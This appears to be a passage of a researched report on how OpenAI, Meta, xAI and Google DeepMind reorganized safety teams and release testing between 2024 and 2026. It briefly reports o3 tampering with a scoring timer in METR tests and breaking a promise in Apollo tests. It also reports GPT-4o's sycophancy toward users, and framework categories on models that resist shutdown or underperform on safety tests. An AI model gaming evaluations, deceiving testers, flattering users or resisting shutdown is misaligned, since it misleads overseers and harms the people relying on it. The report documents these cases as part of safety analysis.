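In *Rosie Campbell*, a profile on the Roots of Progress website, Campbell listed AI agents, digital minds, and AI's effects on what people know and believe among the Policy Frontiers team's subjects. Some of the readiness group's work may have gone to Mission Alignment, but Brundage did not say which projects he was handing over.

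The fate of the planned paper on levels of AI is unclear. Brundage had hoped that he and OpenAI would publish it "before long", so he evidently expected to stay involved after he left. He did not mention the paper when he launched his new institute in January 2026.

The group's work on governing AI agents also has no clear successor. OpenAI still tests what its agents can do as part of releasing them, but the readiness researchers were studying the broader question of what rules companies and governments should apply to software that acts on its own. Employees may well have kept studying that question internally.

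Policy work on dangerous capabilities was the most likely to continue, because OpenAI needed it for launches. The company revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and continued to publish system cards. Frontier safety is also a heading in the public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June under Global Affairs, its label for government relations work. But that agenda sets out what OpenAI wants from lawmakers, while the readiness team had also studied how governments should regulate OpenAI.

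Campbell appears to have taken at least some of the research on digital sentience with her when she left. Her farewell message listed questions she was considering for her next job, including what people should do about AI systems that might be sentient and how to cooperate with systems that have something like goals.

OpenAI has since supported some long-range policy thinking of another kind. By November 2026, Dean Ball was its Head of Strategic Futures. In *The Silent Consensus*, a Harvard lecture that OpenAI published as an essay, Ball (2026) set aside that month's urgent security problems to ask where AI might take society in the longer run. This subject resembles the readiness team's, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI lost all interest in such questions. But Ball's job has no known connection to the old team, and he too was speaking for himself. Giving a public lecture is also very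 different from privately telling the board that the company is not ready.

### Brundage's auditing institute

When Brundage left OpenAI, he was considering six research topics, from chips to the economy, and expected to narrow them down. He settled on one, and in 2025 he co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that launched publicly on 15 January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its basic idea is that AI companies should not assess their own work.

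Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines frontier AI auditing as rigorously checking, from outside the company, developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to companies' private information. AVERI wants to work out how audits should be done, build tools for them and persuade companies and governments to adopt them. It has planned some pilot audits but does not plan to become a large auditing firm.

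At its launch, AVERI published a long paper arguing for such audits, with co-authors from dozens of organizations. Its staff had also helped write AEF-1, the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, which AVERI helped found. Brundage called AEF-1 an early "bronze standard". A better standard would have to settle practical questions, such as when a company must tell auditors about its training process and whether auditors should work on site or use the company's laptops.

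AVERI's Sean McGregor built a tool called BenchRisk, which Brundage described as essentially a benchmark for benchmarks. An auditor could use it on a company's internal safety tests and then vouch for their quality without publishing them. This addresses a problem Brundage raised when he left OpenAI: how a company can prove it is safe without giving away valuable or dangerous secrets.

On the *Scaling Laws* podcast in April 2026, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed weaknesses in California's and New York's AI laws. They also discussed AVERI's proposal that auditors examine the organizations that build AI as well as individual models. The readiness team had done something similar from inside OpenAI.

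The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from people who work at AI companies. Brundage wrote that no donor had provided a majority of the funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered the institute API credits. The credits are useful for research on AI models, but they could also mean that AVERI is partly supported by the companies it wants to see audited.

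### What researchers gained and lost by leaving

Brundage can now publish without OpenAI's review and argue for rules that would bind his former employer. Cunningham gained similar freedom by joining METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He works there on measuring AI capabilities and modeling recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. In July 2026 he and Parker Whitfill wrote about a paper on whether such a process could sustain itself. That subject is much closer to the forecasts in OpenAI's old advert than most of what his former team has published since he left.

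Both lost access to OpenAI's internal information. Public information may have been enough for explaining the pace of AI progress to policymakers, as Brundage expected in 2024. But an audit needs nonpublic information, such as internal test results and details of training and security, which he could have asked colleagues about when he worked at OpenAI. AVERI's program therefore depends on companies giving auditors access voluntarily, or on customers, insurers and governments requiring it. Economists who leave can still use the Signals data, but they cannot query 1.5 million conversations as the ChatGPT study did.

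They also lost the chance to advise on OpenAI's decisions, though it is hard to know how much their advice mattered. Brundage did not publish the gaps in readiness that he had reported to OpenAI's executives and board, so outsiders cannot check which ones the company closed. An adviser without power over launches may achieve very little, and an outside standard could do more if a government or a large insurer adopts it. But standards take years to spread, while an adviser can warn the board about a decision due within days.

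| Strand | New home | Visible output | Evidence of a change in aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic research | Chief economist's team at OpenAI, reportedly under global affairs | ChatGPT use study, Signals data, reports on business use | More on adoption and productivity, less on limiting harm; OpenAI denies Cunningham's charge |
| "Levels of AI" paper | Unclear | Unclear | None either way |
| Governance of AI agents | Unclear, possibly Mission Alignment | No known successor project | None either way |
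| Dangerous-capability policy | OpenAI's Preparedness team and global affairs; AVERI outside | Revised framework and policy agenda; auditing paper and AEF-1 standard | OpenAI's public work serves launches and lobbying; AVERI's is about independent checks |
| Digital sentience | Outside OpenAI, at least in part | Campbell's published questions | Campbell saw no place for her work at OpenAI |

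## OpenAI in 2025: shorter testing and smaller reorganizations

OpenAI closed two long-term safety teams in 2024, and its reorganizations in 2025 were smaller. The head of its Preparedness team took another job at the company, the researchers who shaped ChatGPT's personality moved under the managers who train the model, and the leader of its work on users in distress left for a competitor. The year's more important events concerned release testing. In April, testers complained that they had too little time, and OpenAI rewrote the policy they worked under. Less than two weeks later, it launched a ChatGPT update that it had to withdraw within days.

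### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its own safety staff and outside groups "just days" to test its newest models. One of the newspaper's sources was familiar with the testing of o3, which OpenAI was about to launch, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. This person said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important, and called the new pace "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". The source said OpenAI wanted the model out faster because more people wanted it. The company was also trying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

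The sources compared o3 with GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in 2023. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and someone familiar with that work said testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. If so, a test lasting a week or two could have missed them. Complaints about testing time went back to 2024. Windows Central recalled a report from that year that OpenAI had allegedly planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

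Some complaints were about OpenAI's testing methods. The company had promised to train versions of its models for dangerous tasks, such as work on biological weapons, to see how much they could help a determined user. This extra training, called fine-tuning, requires custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only with older and weaker models. The Decoder noted, for example, that the safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved partway through its development. The public may then get a slightly different model from the one tested.

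OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no common standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that accounts of reduced testing were not very fair. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a year earlier, complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do.

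According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR, the nonprofit that Cunningham later joined, tested earlier checkpoints of the two models for 15 days. That is longer than the "less than a week" in some press accounts but far short of six months. OpenAI also gave outside testers the final launch candidates as well as earlier checkpoints. The card does not give the testing time for OpenAI's own staff, which was the main point in dispute.

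Fifteen days was long enough to find real problems in o3. METR asked the model to speed up a calculation on a chip, and in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, such as by changing the timer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had o3 promise not to use a certain tool, and it then used the tool anyway. Neither group thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe. But METR warned that tests of a finished model can give only limited assurance, and suggested that testing during development might help. On that view, early checkpoints are useful to testers as long as somebody also examines the final model. OpenAI has since listed early checkpoints, along with versions that have fewer safeguards, among the things it deliberately gives outside testers.

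### The revised Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, a few days after the Financial Times story. When Obsolete asked about reduced testing, the spokesperson pointed to the new document.

In it, OpenAI wrote that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without much new training, and therefore needed tests that could keep up with "a faster cadence of model deployment". It divided testing into two stages. Every model the policy covers first goes through automated tests, each with a preset warning score that suggests the model may have become dangerous. If the results are worrying or unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which might include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside evaluation. A model that stays below the warning scores can launch without one, although OpenAI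 promised periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests were measuring the right things.

The new policy openly adapts its testing method to the pace of releases. This is sensible if the automated tests are good substitutes for the slower ones, but if they are not, the error will probably go unnoticed until the next deep dive.

OpenAI also weakened its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. The new framework mentions fine-tuning only as something testers might do if the company plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone who has them retrain it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was "overall happy" with the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" on this point, Obsolete reported. The change has some logic, since people without the weights have fewer ways to retrain a model.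 But the timing looks bad, because the Financial Times had reported just days earlier that OpenAI was not doing these tests on its newest models.

#### Which risks the policy covers

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. To qualify for full tracking, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research met these criteria.

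OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's explanation was that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

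OpenAI made five other subjects "research categories", including nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and models that deliberately do badly on safety tests. It promised to study how these dangers might arise and to develop ways of measuring them. OpenAI thus wrote a commitment to exploratory safety research into a policy about launches. But it set no deadlines or staff numbers, so the work has little protection when OpenAI needs the same people for a launch.

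OpenAI also dropped the rule that testers score a model again with its safeguards on. It called that test flawed and instead asked the Safety Advisory Group to judge whether each safeguard works and whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The change is probably an improvement, because a model that refuses to answer in a test may still answer someone who uses a jailbreak. But it also replaces a fixed limit with the group's judgment, which OpenAI's leadership can overrule.

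#### The clause about rivals

One clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI wrote that it would stay above the other developer's level to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

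A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, strict limits on OpenAI's model hinder honest security researchers and stop few attackers.

The limit on overall risk becomes easier to satisfy once a rival has behaved badly. OpenAI could argue, perhaps correctly, that its own model would add little to a danger that already existed, and the next company could make the same argument. The duty to remain safer than the rival sets a minimum, but one that depends on the rival's conduct. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the clause requires no outside check. The most valuable protection is therefore probably the duty to announce the change, which gives outsiders a chance to object.

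#### Models outside the policy

The framework applies to every "frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers smaller updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. On 14 April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. Obsolete pointed out that the company had also launched Deep Research, a research tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, and that the report called it a frontier model.

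OpenAI released a routine update to GPT-4o ten days after GPT-4.1. The update had a problem unrelated to weapons, cyberattacks or AI research.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI, the update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, found that post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure. The second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on 2 May and is the source for most of what follows.

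#### What changed in training

A language model first learns from a huge body of text. Developers then shape its behavior in a stage called post-training. At OpenAI, the model imitates good answers written by people or other models. It then writes its own answers, which the company rates with several "reward signals". These can measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training makes highly rated answers more likely, so the model's behavior depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

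The April update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user contributed to it, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

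OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, so the numbers below are invented to illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 1.0. If only the primary signal counts, training favors the frank answer. If user approval makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one gets 0.72, so training favors flattery even though nobody chose that as a goal.

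#### What the tests showed

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the new model's personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. The results generally looked good, including those on behavior. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model and comparing their ratings and patterns of use with those of users who kept the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

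OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered answers to people asking about suicide or health. The company had no launch test for sycophancy. It had tests for false statements and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

The warning came from staff who talk at length with each new model before launch, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". They were experienced model designers who knew the company's written rules for model behavior well. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

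#### Why OpenAI launched the update

A few experts had a vague sense that something was wrong with the update, but it had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the company launched it because of the positive signals from users. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," OpenAI wrote. Its automated tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch the behavior, and the A/B test had not measured it in enough detail.

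OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had noticed a problem with the model's behavior. That night the company changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

This is the best-documented case at OpenAI of product measurements outweighing a safety-relevant judgment, because the company itself described both the warning and its decision to go ahead. The warning consisted of vague doubts from testers rather than a clear alarm from a safety team, and its importance is much easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI did not mention a launch deadline, so the episode does not confirm the complaints about testing time. More time might not have helped much, since the company had measured how well users liked the model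 but not how much it flattered them.

OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance and "mirroring", in which a model echoes its user. Their work was not yet part of the launch process, so the people deciding on the launch had no test based on it. This is a strong argument for bringing exploratory research closer to product teams.

#### What changed afterward

OpenAI promised to consider blocking launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, based on indirect measurements or expert impressions, even if A/B tests looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and list known limitations when announcing smaller updates. It also acknowledged that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and said this would become a more meaningful part of its safety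 work.

OpenAI's promise to block launches based on expert testers' impressions directly addresses the mistake it made in April. The promise is hard to verify, however, because outsiders seldom learn when OpenAI has delayed a model over a tester's unease.

OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which some users could try certain models early and give feedback. Fortune (2025) reported a similar arrangement for GPT-5.2, whose performance "alpha customers" tested for several weeks before its December launch. The model came out during a "code red", an internal push to improve ChatGPT as Google and Anthropic caught up. An OpenAI executive said that the code red had helped with the release but did not determine its timing, and that the company had been building the model for many months. The length of the customer testing does not establish how long safety testers had, since testing performance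 is a different job.

### A new job for the head of Preparedness

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team from Mądry in July 2024. On 14 April 2025, Candela announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" three weeks earlier, on a team applying AI to health care. He wrote that he had gone into management in 2009, had grown increasingly disconnected from hands-on work, and was now "back to building". Obsolete reported the change the next day.

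OpenAI gave a similar reason. A spokesperson said that Candela had worked closely on the new framework, was now focusing on areas that excited him, and would probably still contribute to preparedness in some way. Neither account suggests a dispute about safety or a product deadline.

The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had put all governance of preparedness work under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had led the group for two months. Her responsibilities included deciding which safeguards a model needed. Several teams now shared the rest of the preparedness work, such as measuring capabilities and developing safeguards. The spokesperson said the group's one-year terms would balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

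When Candela moved, OpenAI was also spreading the Preparedness team's work across the company. A committee can review evidence well, but a chair who serves for a year is probably less able than a permanent head to build a staff and defend its budget. It can also be harder to tell who is responsible for what. A former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it had been difficult to tell what the company had promised on safety, or whether it had kept those promises. The Preparedness team kept its name, and in 2026 OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

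### Model Behavior joins post-training

The Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, shaped ChatGPT's personality. In an August 2025 memo, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the team would join the much larger Post Training group and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer. TechCrunch obtained the memo and OpenAI confirmed the change, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a TechCrunch story reprinted by Ammon News. Joanne Jang, the team's founder and leader, left it to start OAI Labs, a group inside OpenAI that would invent and prototype ways for people to work with AI.

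Chen's reason was that the team's work should be closer to the development of the company's main models. The Next Web reported that he made a similar case in July 2026 for putting OpenAI's safety organization under research.

The sycophancy episode gives this reasoning some support. The failure began in post-training, where a new reward signal upset the balance among the others. Researchers who understand flattery and emotional reliance are more useful if they can influence the choice of signals before training starts, which is easier if they belong to the group that makes that choice.

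But the merger also put them under a manager whose main job was to improve the models. If they thought an update was unhealthy for users but users loved it in A/B tests, their objection would now go first to someone responsible for both. Before the merger, their own leader could have taken it to Schwarzer's superiors. How much this matters depends on whether OpenAI kept its promise to let such concerns block a launch. If it did, the researchers may have gained influence despite losing their separate team.

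### Andrea Vallone's departure

Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. According to The Decoder, she led research in her last year on how a model should respond to users who become emotionally dependent on it or show signs of a mental health crisis. By then, several families had sued over the suicides of people who had talked to chatbots, some of them teenagers, and the US Senate had held hearings.

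Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026 and reports there to Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining about "shiny products". She has not said that she left for the same reason, and OpenAI gave no public reason for her exit. Briefly's *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* cites two people familiar with her exit, who said that the company had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to a request for comment.

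"Impossible" could mean that the job conflicted with the product, since the warmth and memory that make ChatGPT pleasant to use also help people grow attached to it. It could equally mean that nobody knows how to look after distressed people across hundreds of millions of conversations. Unlike most of the research by OpenAI's departing AGI specialists, Vallone's work concerned people using the product now, and lawsuits gave the company a strong commercial reason to support it.

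Briefly also reported on the departure of Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher interested in models that keep learning from new data without forgetting what they already know. People close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this led to a standoff with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Tworek worked on making models more capable, so if the account is right, safety researchers were not the only people at OpenAI who struggled to get resources for long-term work.

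## Reorganizations at Meta, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's rivals also reorganized their safety staff in these years, but outsiders know much less about how and why. Brundage and Campbell had spoken about OpenAI under their own names, whereas much of the information about Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind comes from leaked documents and anonymous employees. Anthropic announced its main change itself, but the head of one of its safety teams explained very little in a resignation letter.

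### Meta

For years, when Meta planned a new feature for Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, teams of reviewers first considered what harm it could do, such as violating users' privacy, hurting children or helping misleading material spread. These "privacy and integrity reviews" resemble release testing of new AI models, but they cover changes to apps.

People carried out almost all of these reviews until 2025. In May of that year, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, including those for critical algorithm updates and new safety features.

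Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and an AI system assesses the risks from the answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025) explained that the purpose was to launch updates faster. A former executive thought the change would make harm more likely, and other current and former employees warned that AI might overlook serious risks that a human team would have found.

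Meta replied that people would still handle complex cases and that it would automate only "low risks". Products in the European Union would keep a separate review process. The company also said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas.

The 90% figure and the promise about low risks could both be accurate, since most changes to an app are probably minor. But the internal documents also showed Meta considering AI reviews for violent content, misinformation and risks to young people, according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*. Most people would not call those subjects low-risk, even if many individual changes are small.

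The plan therefore depends on how well Meta sorts minor changes from serious ones. The team that wants to launch a feature is the first to describe its risks, in a questionnaire, and may miss or understate the most important one. An experienced reviewer can ask about something the form left out, which is harder for an automated system that works from the answers. But reviewers who no longer have to check thousands of trivial updates could spend more time on the difficult ones. The reports from 2025 came too early to measure whether the new process lets through more harmful changes than the old one.

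Meta's plan is a clear case of a company changing its safety checks to suit its launch schedule. It is weak evidence about exploratory safety research, because the reviewers checked social media features and did not study long-term AI risks.

### xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok. In July 2025 it released a new flagship model, Grok 4, without publishing any safety reports, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. OpenAI had at least offered a reason for omitting GPT-4.1's system card that April.

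#### What former employees told reporters

In February 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI. Within a week, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders said they were leaving, according to *Is safety dead at xAI* (2026). Half of xAI's founders had by then left. The company was already in trouble over safety because people had used Grok to make more than a million sexualized images, including fake images of real women and children.

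One former xAI employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at the company, Futurism reported. Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the image model or the chatbot, and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship.

These quotations come from two anonymous people, at least one of whom had left before the February departures began. News sites repeated them often, but they may not represent the whole group that left. One of the two also said that many people at xAI had grown disillusioned with its lack of safety standards and its focus on sexual content, but this is a second-hand account of colleagues' views.

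Former employees who explained their exits publicly gave different reasons. Vahid Kazemi wrote that all AI labs were building the same thing and that it was boring, according to *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. Another wanted to work on speeding up science, and a third was starting an AI infrastructure company with former colleagues. Counting the February departures as a protest over safety would be a mistake. But the former employees' silence about safety does not contradict the two anonymous accounts, because people who plan to raise money or find customers have good reasons not to criticize Musk in public.

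#### Musk's reply

Musk said on X that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution" that required parting with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He responded to the criticism about safety by saying that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI, in contrast to a "fake department" that has no power and exists to calm outsiders. He said that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams and made the safest car and the safest rocket.

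Musk thus argued that xAI did not need a separate safety team, without disputing that it lacked one. Part of his argument is reasonable. A safety team without power can make a company look more careful than it is, and OpenAI's AGI Readiness team had no power over launches.

The comparison with rockets is much weaker. A rocket explosion is obvious to every engineer who worked on the rocket, but a harmful AI model can look like a success, as the sycophantic version of ChatGPT did at first. Somebody has to look for such problems, and engineers with a launch to finish are unlikely to have the time. Exploratory research suffers even more when safety is everyone's job, since hardly anyone would choose to study the risks of future systems while their manager is waiting for a feature.

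#### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former AI engineer at xAI, has made a similar accusation in court. He claims he repeatedly complained to supervisors that the company was not prioritizing safety while it developed Grok. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present on safety to its leaders.

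These are allegations from one side of an employment dispute. They deserve more attention than anonymous remarks because Kim can be questioned about them and the case could produce internal messages or testimony from his managers. If xAI's leaders did agree to hear his presentation, someone at the company was willing to listen to safety concerns in 2025, and the "dead org" of early 2026 would be fairly recent.

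### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind builds Google's Gemini models. Since 2024, Google has moved its responsibility teams, which work on AI ethics and safety, both into and out of the lab.

#### The moves of 2024

At the start of 2024, Google's main internal watchdog for AI ethics was Responsible Innovation, a team of about 30 people in its global affairs division, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The team's founder, Jen Gennai, left her role that January, and Google split the team. A spokesperson said 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and was also part of global affairs, while the others stayed where they were. The article's sources said nobody appeared to have lost their job. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

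DeepMind brought its safety and alignment teams together under Anca Dragan in 2024. She promised to put more resources into the work and to commit to a framework for evaluating model risks, but did not promise that any model would be perfectly safe.

In April, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. The company had recently moved other responsibility teams to trust and safety, where it was investing more in AI testing. It said the changes would clarify who was accountable for what.

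The following year, Mark Chen gave much the same reason for moving OpenAI's Model Behavior team into post-training, and the same trade-off between influence and independence applies here.

#### The publication rules of 2025

DeepMind built much of its reputation on published science. More than two million researchers have used AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it.

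In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

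The main reason was competition. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it for anyone to use. OpenAI then built its GPT models on it, and investors worried that Google had given up its lead. A current DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models did badly, along with research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A rule against giving away commercial secrets should affect papers on training faster models more than papers on making them safe. Withholding results about how models fail affects safety research much more directly, because much of the field consists of finding such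 failures. A delay can be justified, for example to give another company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. Avoiding embarrassment is a worse reason, and it would lead a company to publish only its successes.

DeepMind said the new process kept researchers from wasting effort by making clear early on what they could publish. It also said it still published hundreds of papers a year, as reported in *Shifting Tides* on joshuaberkowitz.us. Like OpenAI in its answer to Tom Cunningham, DeepMind did not say in this reply which results it had held back.

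The evidence of restrictions is stronger for DeepMind than for OpenAI. Seven people described specific rules to one newspaper, such as the six-month wait, and the company defended its process. A former researcher said DeepMind now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The complaint was about research in general, so safety researchers may have had either more or less freedom than their colleagues.

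#### New leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, would move from chief executive of the lab to chairman. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company in which Google would invest.

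Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for DeepMind. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that Google was partly absorbing the lab and that power was moving from London to Google's California headquarters. One called it a "small step" in a longer trend. Google disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research freedom, and that Hassabis and many other leaders would stay in London.

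When the change came, Google's next main model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates, and engineers blamed the company for neglecting AI coding. One engineer said that when something performs badly, Google usually responds with a huge reorganization that moves computing power and changes priorities.

Reorganizations also affected researchers outside safety. In July, PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relayed a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the past year. AlphaFold had brought the lab a Nobel Prize, but that gave its researchers little protection when the company wanted them elsewhere. Safety researchers with less to show for their work were unlikely to be treated better.

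#### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

Three weeks after the leadership change, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs. The newspaper had seen the internal email announcing the decision. The move was part of a wider reorganization planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

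The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is a standard part of release testing. It also studies chatbots' psychological effects on users, work that could be testing or exploratory research depending on who sets the questions.

Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Drecksler (2026), *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but the company turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentioned fears that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

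In 2024 Google said that responsibility teams should be close to the people building the models, but its reason for the 2026 change was that these teams should be close to each other. Both arrangements have advantages, and the new one is less strange than the headlines about lobbying suggest. In early 2024 the global affairs division included compliance and trust and safety as well as public policy, so if it still does, the team will have colleagues who do similar work.

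The move could make the testers more independent in one respect, because they would no longer answer to the executives who were under pressure to release Gemini 3.5 Pro. But they would answer to a division that speaks for Google to governments. That division would want to prevent a disaster that could bring strict new laws, but it might also prefer not to have alarming test results in writing while it was arguing against those laws.

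Access is a more serious problem. Testers who work in the lab can hear about a new training method informally and start planning tests for it, but testers in another division would depend on the Gemini teams to tell them. That would make it harder to test models during development, as METR had suggested.

Google moved a team with important testing duties out of DeepMind but kept at least some research groups there, and the people in those groups may be less affected. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's decision to close AGI Readiness and keep Preparedness.

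#### Protests over contracts and military work

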